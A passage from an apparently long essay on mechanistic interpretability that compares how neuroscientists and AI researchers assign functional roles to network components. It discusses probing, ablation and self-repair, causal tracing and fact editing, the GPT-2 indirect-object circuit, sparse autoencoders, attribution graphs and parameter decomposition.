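The conclusion follows partly because the definition contains the word "function". Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs can run the network without identifying mechanisms in this sense. Cummins's account also leaves open how to describe the capacity. One could use only numbers, saying that the small network's capacity is to output 0, 1, 1 and 0 for its four possible inputs, and that h₂ contributes by lowering the last output from 2 to 0.

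The purely numerical version becomes useless for a language model. The model's capacity would be an enormous table that lists the probability of each next word for every possible text. A component's role would be an equally long list of the changes it makes to those probabilities. Predicting what the component will do with a text that is not on the list requires describing what the texts it affects have in common. Any such description is a concept above the level of weights and activations, though not necessarily one that anyone had beforehand.

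### Neurons that respond to pressure

A complete account of what makes a component respond may not settle what it does. Pressing on a closed eye makes a person see patches of light, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Describing these neurons as detectors of "light or pressure" therefore predicts their activity better than describing them as detectors of "light", yet no one thinks the retina is partly an organ of touch. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023), in *Do Retinal Neurons Also Represent Somatosensory Inputs?*, argue that choosing between descriptions of neurons by how well they fit the data can lead to such absurd results. They think researchers must also consider the neurons' purposeful function as part of a biological system, even though judgements about function may be more subjective.

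The same problem can arise in a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons might respond to dogs and also to one pattern of random static. Recording the neuron's response to every possible image would only confirm that it responds to both. If the static never appears in training or in use, "dog detector" is a sensible description for most purposes. "Dog or static" is better for an engineer worried that someone might use the static to fool the network.

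A trained network has no evolutionary purpose, but its training record shows whether the static ever occurred. The record is less helpful with polysemantic neurons, because everything they respond to may have occurred in training. The network may use each of those responses, so a researcher cannot dismiss one the way biologists dismiss the retina's response to pressure on the eye. Biologists can do so because they already know that the retina is for seeing, but nobody starts out knowing what a neuron in the middle of a language model is for.

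Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, accept that neuroscientists use "representation" ambiguously, and think this will have to continue until neuroscientists know what form a good explanation of a mental capacity takes. They expect that researchers will often be able to say what they were searching for only after they have found it. A commenter on their article replied that neuroscience needs only correlations and causes, and that talk of representation merely adds assumptions about meaning. But a purely causal description treats light and pressure alike, so it can't explain why a textbook chapter on the retina discusses light at length and barely mentions pressure. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's position supports the role claim but counts against the priority claim, since they expect the right concepts to emerge from the research.

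### What interpretability took from neuroscience

These arguments concern brains, but people who study artificial networks work in much the same way. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, claims that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with simple networks. These include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, as Hubel and Wiesel did with neurons in the visual system in 1959. They also ablate parts of a network, much as neuroscientists burn or cool parts of a brain. Some of the best-known findings are similar too. Neuroscientists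 reported a neuron for the actress Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers reported one for Donald Trump.

Sharkey describes his own claims as vague and partly subjective, and says one could equally well view the field as a branch of machine learning. But his history includes a case where borrowing more from neuroscience would have helped. Polysemantic neurons were an unwelcome surprise to interpretability researchers in the 2010s, although neuroscientists had been describing "mixed selectivity" since perhaps 1998.

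If ranking the most activating inputs can mislead researchers about a brain, it can mislead them about an artificial network for the same reason. But sharing a method with neuroscience does not show that artificial networks are as hard to explain as brains. In a reply to Sharkey, Adam Shai notes that researchers have for some years had intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on. He takes their limited progress as weak evidence that the framework borrowed from neuroscience is wrong, and not merely that brains are hard to measure. Sharkey agrees that the framework may be wrong but suspects that a better one is closer to current ideas than Shai thinks.

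### What full access changes

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observes that, for an artificial network, we know every connection, how every unit behaves, the rule that adjusted the connections and everything the network encountered in training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude that because nothing about the learning process is hidden, the main obstacle to a theory of such systems is their complexity. Researchers can also rerun an experiment with one number changed and everything else the same. Incomplete data account for much of the difficulty with the worm, but that objection does not apply to artificial networks.

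It also helps with the problem that many circuits can produce one behaviour. Compare the network described earlier, whose output is h₁ − 2h₂, with another network of eight numbers:

- g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output = g₁ + g₂

Both networks output 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so testing them on the four ordinary inputs cannot distinguish them. Anyone who reads the weights, however, can see that the original network adds up its inputs and then corrects the total, while this one measures how far each input exceeds the other. Full access to a single network is therefore enough to identify the kind of difference in method found between the owl and the gerbil.

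The comparison also shows how a task description can mislead. A researcher who knows that the task is to add two binary digits might expect to find a carry. In the original network, h₂ is a carry. The new network has no carry, because g₁ and g₂ are both 0 when the inputs are 0 and 0 and also when they are 1 and 1. Unusual inputs can reveal the difference without inspecting the weights. Given 3 and 0, the original network outputs −1 and the new one outputs 3. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends behavioural studies of this sort, which use edge cases and patterns of failure to look for evidence of a particular algorithm.

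Full access also makes interventions more informative. Krakauer worries that a neuroscientist who finds one way the brain produces a behaviour cannot know how many others it has. In an artificial network, the weights contain every alternative route, but finding them all is hard because a network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ combinations that one could ablate.

Even a complete recording of a network's activity doesn't show which capacity to explain, or which of the activity is relevant to it. While a language model chooses a verb, it may also be keeping track of the topic, the tone and the end of the sentence, and the recording contains all of this at once. Krakauer and colleagues make the same point about the processor study. They imagine that the researchers had recorded all the chip's activity while a person played an entire game, and had analysed it with better methods. In their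 view, this still wouldn't reveal how the chip is organised, because there would be endless patterns to choose from and no hypothesis about what the chip has to do. An engineer copying the machine would begin with the game itself, noting what moves on the screen, how the score changes and how the joystick affects both.

Analysis can uncover structure even when nobody has a hypothesis about the task, so these neuroscientists are too pessimistic about it. Saying what the structure is for is harder. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) describes a network that has to remember the frequency of a stimulus during a delay. Analysis of the trained network reveals a line attractor, a line of states in its activation space along which activity stays where it is instead of drifting back to one resting point. We can describe this geometry without knowing the task. But to call the line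 a memory, with each position representing a frequency, we need to know what the network has to remember and when.

The training objective supplies some of that knowledge. Biologists have to discover which of an animal's responses matter to its life, whereas a network's developers choose what training rewards. Knowing the objective helps a lot when the network has one narrow task. But a language model is trained to predict the next word, and nearly everything inside it contributes to that in some way, so knowing the objective does little to distinguish one component's role from another's.

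### Understanding the recipe instead of the result

Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, traces much of the controversy over deep networks as models of the brain to disagreement about what counts as scientific progress. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, hold that we understand a network by knowing its architecture, objective and learning rule, rather than by studying its parts. This view is attractive because a program that defines and trains a network can be short even if the trained network has billions of weights.

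*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* compares this approach to explaining an organism by its evolution or development. The approach can show why a structure is useful or even necessary for a task, which a description of the finished circuit may not. But the primer calls the link from the three ingredients to the trained network "typically not rigorous".

Simon and colleagues want to make it rigorous with a theory they call learning mechanics. They point to cases where mathematics already describes learning completely, such as networks without nonlinear steps, and to simple laws that relate the performance of large networks to their size and training data. They mainly want the theory to predict aggregate quantities, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability, and compare the relationship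 between the two to that between physics and biology.

A theory of this kind might explain why networks in general develop line attractors or polysemantic neurons, but it would explain less about a particular component. The two small networks have the same architecture and could have the same objective and learning rule, and training could produce either one depending on its random starting weights. Only one of them contains a carry. Someone who also had the starting weights and the exact order of the training examples could rerun the training and get the right network, but would still have to interpret its eight numbers. This view of understanding also relies on functional concepts, since an objective is a statement of what the network is supposed to accomplish.

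### Are networks understood because people designed them?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that there is no mystery to solve, because experts already know the mechanistic structure of artificial networks, which people designed and built, as well as what the networks are for and what mathematical function they have to approximate. They add that we can understand a network without always being able to predict or control it, as with pendulums and databases. In their view, claims that nobody understands these systems help to sell "artificial intelligence" by mystifying it.

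In June 2026 the blogger kripken, who has a background in neuroscience and computer science, published a reply based on Marr's levels. Kripken grants that we know a network's goal, at the top level, and its arithmetic, at the bottom, but maintains that we do not know the algorithms in between. Kripken's example is a conventional chess program. An opponent may know that the program plays chess and have the computer it runs on, but would gain far more from learning that it looks only three moves ahead, because the program would miss a threat that takes four moves. When people train a network to play chess, they don't specify how far it should look ahead or whether it should memorise positions. Another blogger, segyges, describes training as a search in which the builder knows the problem and knows that the computer has found some solution, but not what the solution is.

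Guest and colleagues answer this in a passage that kripken quotes, where they ask whether understanding a single unit already implies a mechanistic understanding of many. The small networks suggest that it does not. No single unit of the form max(0, ax₁ + bx₂ + c) can detect that exactly one input is on. To output 1 for each input alone, it needs a + c = 1 and b + c = 1, and to output 0 when neither input is on, it needs c ≤ 0. With both inputs on, it then outputs 2 − c, which is at least 2, when it should output 0. Three units can do it, but only in certain arrangements, and knowing how each unit works doesn't reveal which arrangement training has produced.

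Guest and colleagues also hold that the data a network has compressed and stored is what remains unknown. Kripken replies that data can be compressed in many ways, each of which is an algorithm. A chess network trained on more games than it can store might keep only a rule for valuing pieces and use it to evaluate new positions. Kripken does not claim to know how sophisticated such algorithms are in practice, and considers it an open question whether training finds anything beyond statistical shortcuts.

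The disagreement is partly about the word "understand", as kripken acknowledges. Guest and colleagues are right that these systems are not sealed boxes, as the philosopher Chirimuuta also argues. They are also right that not knowing a network's algorithm is no reason to suspect that it has a mind. But the functional role they say we know is that of the whole network. We can learn the roles of parts from the design only where designers chose those roles, as engineers did for the adders in the 6502. The designers of a transformer know that an attention head moves information between positions, because they built it to do that, but they have to find out what a particular head moves and what later components do with it.

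## What goes wrong when a component is found but its role is not known?

Researchers can single out a neuron or an attention head in many ways, and each way supports a different claim about it. Hu and colleagues separate five claims: information is present in a component, the network uses that information, the component affects the network's behaviour, it performs a particular operation, and its operation fits together with those of other components. Many of the field's documented mistakes come from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for the next.

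### What does a neuron respond to?

To find out what information a neuron carries, researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, an early language model, using four collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Looking at only one collection would have led researchers to a simple but misleading description of the neuron.

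Other neurons behaved in the same way. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences, so the patterns were real. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators also agreed on a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for random directions in BERT's activation space. Finding a pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit of the network.

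Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster of sentences lies at the far end for each dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every description on several datasets. In their 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues add that top examples show only a correlation, and that what people see in them depends on the concepts they already have. This complicates the priority claim that an inspector needs the right concepts in advance, because an inspector with many concepts may also recognise things that are not there.

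### Information that the network does not use

To look for information more systematically, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about that property.

The network may not use the information a component carries. In the second small network in the previous section, the hidden units measure how far each input exceeds the other, and the network adds the two results. When exactly one input is on, a probe could tell which one from the hidden units with perfect accuracy. The output is 1 in either case, so this information has no effect on it.

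In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed that a probe can detect a property that did not help the network with its training task. They studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs. In one type of network, a probe then identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. When they tested whether the subject was singular or plural, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%.

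Much of this information was already in the networks' inputs, which were lists of numbers, one per word, produced by earlier training on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random numbers instead, a probe's accuracy on tense in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still better than guessing. They studied only types of network that came before transformers, but *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about BERT by removing a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations and measuring how much BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not reliably show whether BERT used it.

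Neuroscientists face the same problem. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could tell what category of object people were seeing from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use a successful probe only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, and that they need interventions to confirm those hypotheses.

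### A gate and its content

An intervention can show that a component matters and still leave its role open. Imagine that part of a network answers yes-or-no questions by computing

output = g × v

where a positive output means yes and a negative output means no. The component v carries the answer, as +1 or −1. The component g is a gate, which is 1 when the text is a question and 0 when it is not. A researcher tests the network on a set of questions, half of which have the answer yes. Since every text in the set is a question, g is always 1.

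| Intervention | Applied to v | Applied to g |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | Output 0, accuracy at chance | Output 0, accuracy at chance |
| Replace with its average over the test set | Output 0, accuracy at chance | No change |
| Patch from a question with the opposite answer | Answer flips | No change |

Setting either v or g to zero produces an output that favours neither answer, so this kind of ablation doesn't distinguish them. Patching between a yes question and a no question does, because v differs between the two questions and g does not. But a researcher who used only patching would conclude that g is irrelevant. Similarly, patching between prompts that ask for the capitals of France and Italy doesn't reveal that the answer is a city, because that is true for both prompts.

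From both tests, the researcher learns that the network depends on g and that g doesn't distinguish yes from no, but not what g does. The results would be the same if g were a constant that only set the size of the output. To discover that g detects questions, the researcher has to include some texts that aren't questions, and a researcher who has never considered the difference between questions and other texts may not think to do so.

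The formula doesn't distinguish the roles of g and v, because swapping them leaves the product unchanged. If every answer in the test set were yes but only some of the texts were questions, v would be constant and patching would single out g. A large enough table of numbers would tell the two components apart without mentioning gates or answers. But like the table of next-word probabilities in the previous section, it would not help with a text it doesn't list.

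Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and working out what else should follow from it. If g is a gate for questions, replacing its value with the one it takes on a statement should bring the output to 0 whatever the answer is, while using its value from a different question should change nothing.

Real ablations can also lower performance by putting the network in a state it never normally enters. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activations are seldom exactly zero. Performance may therefore drop simply because an activation was set to zero. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song falls apart at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the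 song worsens for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that normally receive signals from the region, which made the region look more essential to singing than it was.

### Compensation after an ablation

The rest of a network can also make a component look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* by comparing a head's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the head's output adds directly to the score of the correct next word. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

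Researchers ablated each head separately in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, over a million words and word pieces. For many heads, the rest of the model compensated to some degree for the loss, and the same happened in models of other sizes and families. The compensation was rarely complete, and it varied so much from word to word that no simple rule described it. On some words the score even rose after the ablation.

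It is tempting to say that the network has backups for these heads, but that describes a role, and some of the compensation has a duller cause. Before it computes the scores, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. In Rushing and Nanda's formula for a head with nothing after it except this division, the change in the score is

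(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which rescaling by S/S′ raises to 9.69. The score therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation for direct effects. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, and so have less to cancel when one of those components is removed.

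A small effect after ablation can therefore mean that a head does little, that another component does the same thing, or that the remaining signals have grown. The size of the effect is not enough to tell which. Parker's example of a neuron that takes over from a silenced one covers only the second possibility. The other two do not require a backup component.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Studies of factual recall offer a practical test of what we can learn from localisation. Causal tracing is a method for finding the layers that carry a fact. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns. Layers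 that restore a lot of it appear to carry the fact. This work led to ROME, a method that makes a model state a different fact by changing the weights of one of the layers identified by tracing.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the tracing results predicted where such edits would work. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J got right, traced each one, and edited it at various layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. Choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

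One objection to these figures is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But they found much the same with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They tested models of up to six billion weights on short English statements, so other kinds of knowledge in larger models could behave differently.

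An edit can succeed even in a place where the information is not stored. Changing the gate g from 1 to −1 turns a yes into a no, although g carries no information about the answer. The change also reverses every other answer. Because edits can have such side effects, researchers check whether an edit to the location of Paris also affects Marseille. A more selective edit could override the answer to one question without changing the others.

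Hase and colleagues similarly propose that information in GPT-J builds up over many layers, and that an edit at one layer may override what has accumulated at others. If so, tracing and editing measure different things, and the editing results do not refute the tracing results. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, suggest instead that researchers may have assigned the wrong operation to these layers because they never spelled out the steps by which the model produces its answer. Both explanations fit the data. Choosing between them would require knowing what each layer does to the fact as it passes through, which neither tracing nor editing measures.

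### A circuit whose heads have roles

Vilas and colleagues complain that much of the field equates finding a component with explaining a mechanism. They note that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but understood what each part did only after someone proposed the steps of the computation. They cite a study of a small language model as a good example of going beyond finding components.

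That study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, predicts the last word of a sentence in which one person gives something to another. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The answer is Mary, the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names so far, discard any that occur twice and output the one that is left. The researchers identified 26 heads that are mostly responsible for this behavior, sorted them into seven classes, and matched the three main classes to these three steps. Heads in the first class detect that John has occurred before, those in the second make later heads attend less to John, and those in the third, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

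The researchers worked backwards from the output. To find the heads that affect it directly, they replaced each head's contribution with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the output. Replacing the contributions of a few heads in the last layers made a large difference. They then proposed that these heads attend to the right name and copy whatever they attend to, and tested both parts. On average, the heads gave the right name 59% of their attention. The more attention a head gave to either name, the more its output favoured that name (the correlation was above 0.81). Finally, the researchers passed each name through each head's weights as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

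The last test matters most for identifying the role because it covers names in general, while removing a head shows only that the model fails on these sentences without it. Disrupting the heads that steer attention away from John also makes the model less likely to prefer Mary, even though those heads do something different. Researchers can distinguish the two groups by tracing the path through which each one affects the output.

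Wang and colleagues had also anticipated the problem of the constant gate. They ablated heads by replacing their activations with averages, which preserves any information that stays the same across the averaged sentences. Every test sentence repeats one name, so averaging over the test sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, a choice that depended on already suspecting that repetition mattered.

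Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their account was incomplete. They tested whether the circuit performed the task as well as the whole model, included every component the model uses for it, and contained nothing irrelevant. It did better than a simpler circuit but failed the hardest tests. Some heads make the correct name less likely, and the researchers could only speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Other heads copy the name only when the usual name movers are missing, so removing components to study the circuit changes what the remaining ones do. The study also leaves the neurons between the attention layers unexplained, although removing all but the first layer of them makes the model unable to do the task.

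Sharkey and colleagues report that early circuits did not match their models closely, and that measures of the match depend on how researchers do the ablation. They also cite evidence that a circuit can reproduce a model's average performance on a task and still be a poor guide to its behaviour on individual examples. How well GPT-2 small performs the task is less clear too. It gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own run, which leaves failures that an account of how the heads produce the right name doesn't explain.

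Still, this explanation is much better than a list of 26 important heads because it gives their roles. The researchers had the concepts "name" and "repeated" from the start, and they chose the task partly because it has an algorithm that people can understand, which fits the priority claim. But they had not set out to find backup heads or heads that work against the right answer, and discovered both by inspecting the parts.

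### How the roles fit together

Knowing the role of each part may still leave the organisation of the whole unclear. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember briefly which movement to make. During the wait, the activity of neurons in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. Each half might have been maintaining the plan on its own, or the two might have depended on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either half can maintain the plan, and a connection between them allows one to restore the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown what restores the activity.

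In language models, comparing the locations of circuits can lead to a different conclusion from comparing what they can do. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in five models on ten tasks. Half of the tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement between subject and verb, and half tested abilities such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for different tasks about form had few parts in common, which suggests that the models have no single mechanism for grammar. Yet a circuit for one of these tasks performed the other tasks about form better than it performed the tasks in the other half. Hanna and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks about form may share mechanisms, a sign they would have missed if they had compared only the circuits' locations.

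### When is finding a component enough?

Finding components narrows the search. Wang and colleagues could not have tested detailed ideas about every head in every position, and their circuit uses only 1.1% of those combinations. Locating a component can also be useful even if nobody works out its role.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the balance between the two letters shifted the model's preference between two answers. They searched for small sets of attention heads that passed two tests. Ablating the heads had to remove the shift, and patching in their average outputs from strings with the other balance had to reproduce it. They required both tests because ablation might remove the shift just by disrupting the model. In the ablation test, sets of one to twelve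 heads accounted for 65.5% to 91.6% of the shift.

The search used the size of these effects and needed no description of what each head does. The results still carried over to ordinary language. In a second task, the model read sixteen reports about an item's state, such as open or closed, and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads that Li and colleagues had chosen using only letter strings lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers.

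Heads chosen for one arrangement of the letters did not always work in another. When Li and colleagues patched eight such heads in strings with a different arrangement, the scores ranged from 0.89 to −0.84. A score of 1 means that patching reproduced the shift exactly, and a negative score means that the result was further from the shift than with no patching. Without knowing what the heads compute, it is hard to predict how well patching them will work in new conditions.

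A developer can also edit a model without knowing a component's role if the result can be checked directly. ROME changed facts successfully even though tracing poorly predicted the best layer to edit for each fact. After correcting a fact, the developer can test the model on the original sentence, on paraphrases and on similar facts. If it passes, the developer doesn't need to know whether the edited layer used to store the old fact or now just overrides it. The tests are less reassuring if the model will also have to reason from the new fact in ways that nobody has tested.

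For monitoring, Sharkey and colleagues accept probes that merely correlate with a property, provided that the correlation holds on the inputs the monitor will receive. They warn that a network has so many activations that some will match a property by accident, and recommend testing probes on data that differ from the training data. Whether a correlation is enough also depends on the monitor's purpose. Suppose a bank uses a network to assess loan applications, and a probe can read an applicant's sex from the network's activations. The probe could sort the applications by sex whether or not the network uses that information, but it could not show that the network discriminates, because that depends on what later components do with the information.

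## Can the parts be found without assuming any concepts?

Wang and colleagues chose both their units, the attention heads, and their concepts before they began. But the network may not use the expected concepts, and someone who studies heads one at a time may miss a computation that several heads share. Bottom-up methods are meant to avoid both mistakes by using a numerical criterion to divide the network and naming the pieces afterwards. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* because researchers then don't have to guess in advance what form the network's computation takes. If these methods worked without any such guess, the priority claim would be false, and the role claim would apply only to the naming.

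### Dividing up the activations

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations as mixtures of a few recurring ingredients. Let x be the list of activations at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. The autoencoder approximates x by a weighted sum of entries from a dictionary that it learns:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each entry dᵢ is a direction in activation space with length 1, and its strength fᵢ is zero or positive. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers, but only a few should have a strength above zero for any given x. Training therefore adjusts the directions, along with a small network that computes the strengths from x, to minimise

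‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest strengths. Up to this point, nobody has to name a concept. A researcher or a language model then reads the passages on which an entry is strongest and writes a label for it. These labels can be wrong in the same way as those given to BERT's neurons from their top examples.

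The small network whose output is h₁ − 2h₂ shows what an autoencoder can and can't find. Suppose each input is 0, 1 or 2. The hidden units depend only on the total of the two inputs, and for totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4 their activations are (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). A dictionary with two entries, in the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), can reproduce these exactly. A researcher would label the first "the total is at least one" and the second "the excess over one". A dictionary with four entries can instead have one for each total, so that only one is active at a time. The penalty favours this larger dictionary. For a total of 3, for example, the strengths add up to about 3.6 instead of 3.8, even though the network has no separate machinery for that total.

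Autoencoders for real networks have the same problem, called feature splitting. As the dictionary grows, several narrow entries replace a broad one. Sharkey cites work by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) as evidence that small dictionaries miss some features, while the entries in larger ones can be broken down further. Bushnaq and colleagues observed splitting in transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but approximate what a layer does to its input. When they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 entries to 32,000, the number in use grew roughly in proportion, and a further check indicated that the extra entries came from splitting rather than new discoveries.

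Splitting means that the numerical criterion alone can't identify one list of features as the network's own. Someone has to choose the dictionary size and the value of λ, and these choices affect which features appear. The entries can still be useful, just as a coarse map and a fine map can both be accurate.

The choice of data also matters. If the training inputs are always 0 or 1, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (2, 1) is ideal, and the obvious labels are "exactly one input is on" and "both inputs are on". If the inputs are instead 3 and 0, the hidden units have the values 3 and 2. The closest match in the dictionary is 1.6 times (2, 1), so the entry labelled "both inputs are on" becomes active although one input is off.

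Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million entries for a single layer of GPT-4. When its approximation replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as it would have with 10% of its training compute, so the autoencoder left out a good deal of what the model uses.

### Connecting the entries

A list of features does not show how the network gets from one to another. An attribution graph adds arrows between them, each with an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another on a particular input. In the simplest version, the contribution is the later feature's sensitivity to the earlier one multiplied by the earlier one's strength. In the small network with inputs 1 and 1, h₁ contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to the output and h₂ contributes −2 × 1 = −2, for a total of 0. With inputs 1 and 0, h₂ contributes nothing, so the graph depends on the input.

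Researchers at Anthropic drew such graphs for production language models in 2025, and used them to study how a model adds numbers, among other things. They replaced the layers of neurons with transcoders whose entries can write to several later layers. They then ran the model on a prompt, calculated the contributions and kept the entries that mattered most for the answer. To make the result readable, they grouped entries with related meanings by hand. The method therefore relies on functional information when researchers pick the prompt and the output to explain, and again when they decide which entries have related meanings.

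Gao, Rajaram and colleagues point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that these graphs did not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The connections meant to hold across all inputs were also noisy, so researchers had to draw a new graph for each prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues, who use attribution graphs themselves, add that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone. An arrow shows how strongly one feature influenced a later one on one prompt, but not the rule by which the later feature depends on the earlier one.

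### Dividing up the weights

Sharkey traces many of these problems to the field's lack of a good definition of a feature. He proposes defining features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms, so that researchers would look for mechanisms first. In the small network, the same additions produce every total, so no mechanism responds to "the total is three" in particular, and it would not be a feature in this sense.

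Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms by writing a network's weights as a sum of pieces. In an interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey says that the pieces should add up to the original weights, that as few as possible should be in use on any one input, and that each should involve as little machinery as possible. Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single piece.

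The version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026 works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple pieces, u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, plus a remainder that training keeps small. Each piece reads one direction in the matrix's input (v) and writes one direction to its output (u).
2. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (it must stay).
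3. The procedure weakens or removes the unimportant pieces, both in random combinations and in combinations that it has searched for because they do the most damage. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates so that the model's output changes as little as possible.
4. One penalty keeps the total importance low. Another falls on pieces that are important very often, which encourages a piece with two unrelated jobs to split.

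The input weights of the small network are four 1s. They could be treated as a single piece that reads x₁ + x₂ and writes the result to both hidden units, or as two pieces, one for each input. Over the four pairs of 0s and 1s, the network needs the single piece three times and the separate pieces four times altogether, because the pair 1, 1 requires both. The criterion therefore favours the single piece, which reads the total. In the thin functional description of this network, a person had to choose the total as the quantity worth mentioning, but here counting the pieces in use identifies it.

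That is the best argument for the bottom-up approach, but the result depends on which inputs occur. If the pair 1, 1 never occurred, the network would need two uses under either option, and the penalty on frequently used pieces would favour a separate piece for each input. The description would then no longer include the total, even though the weights were the same.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 67 million weights and four layers. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and on average 205 of these mattered at any one position in a text. Feature splitting didn't seem to occur. By a stricter count, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in runs with half to four times the original number available. Bushnaq and colleagues explain this by the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, since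 a piece invented for one narrow case would spoil the output whenever it stayed on in another.

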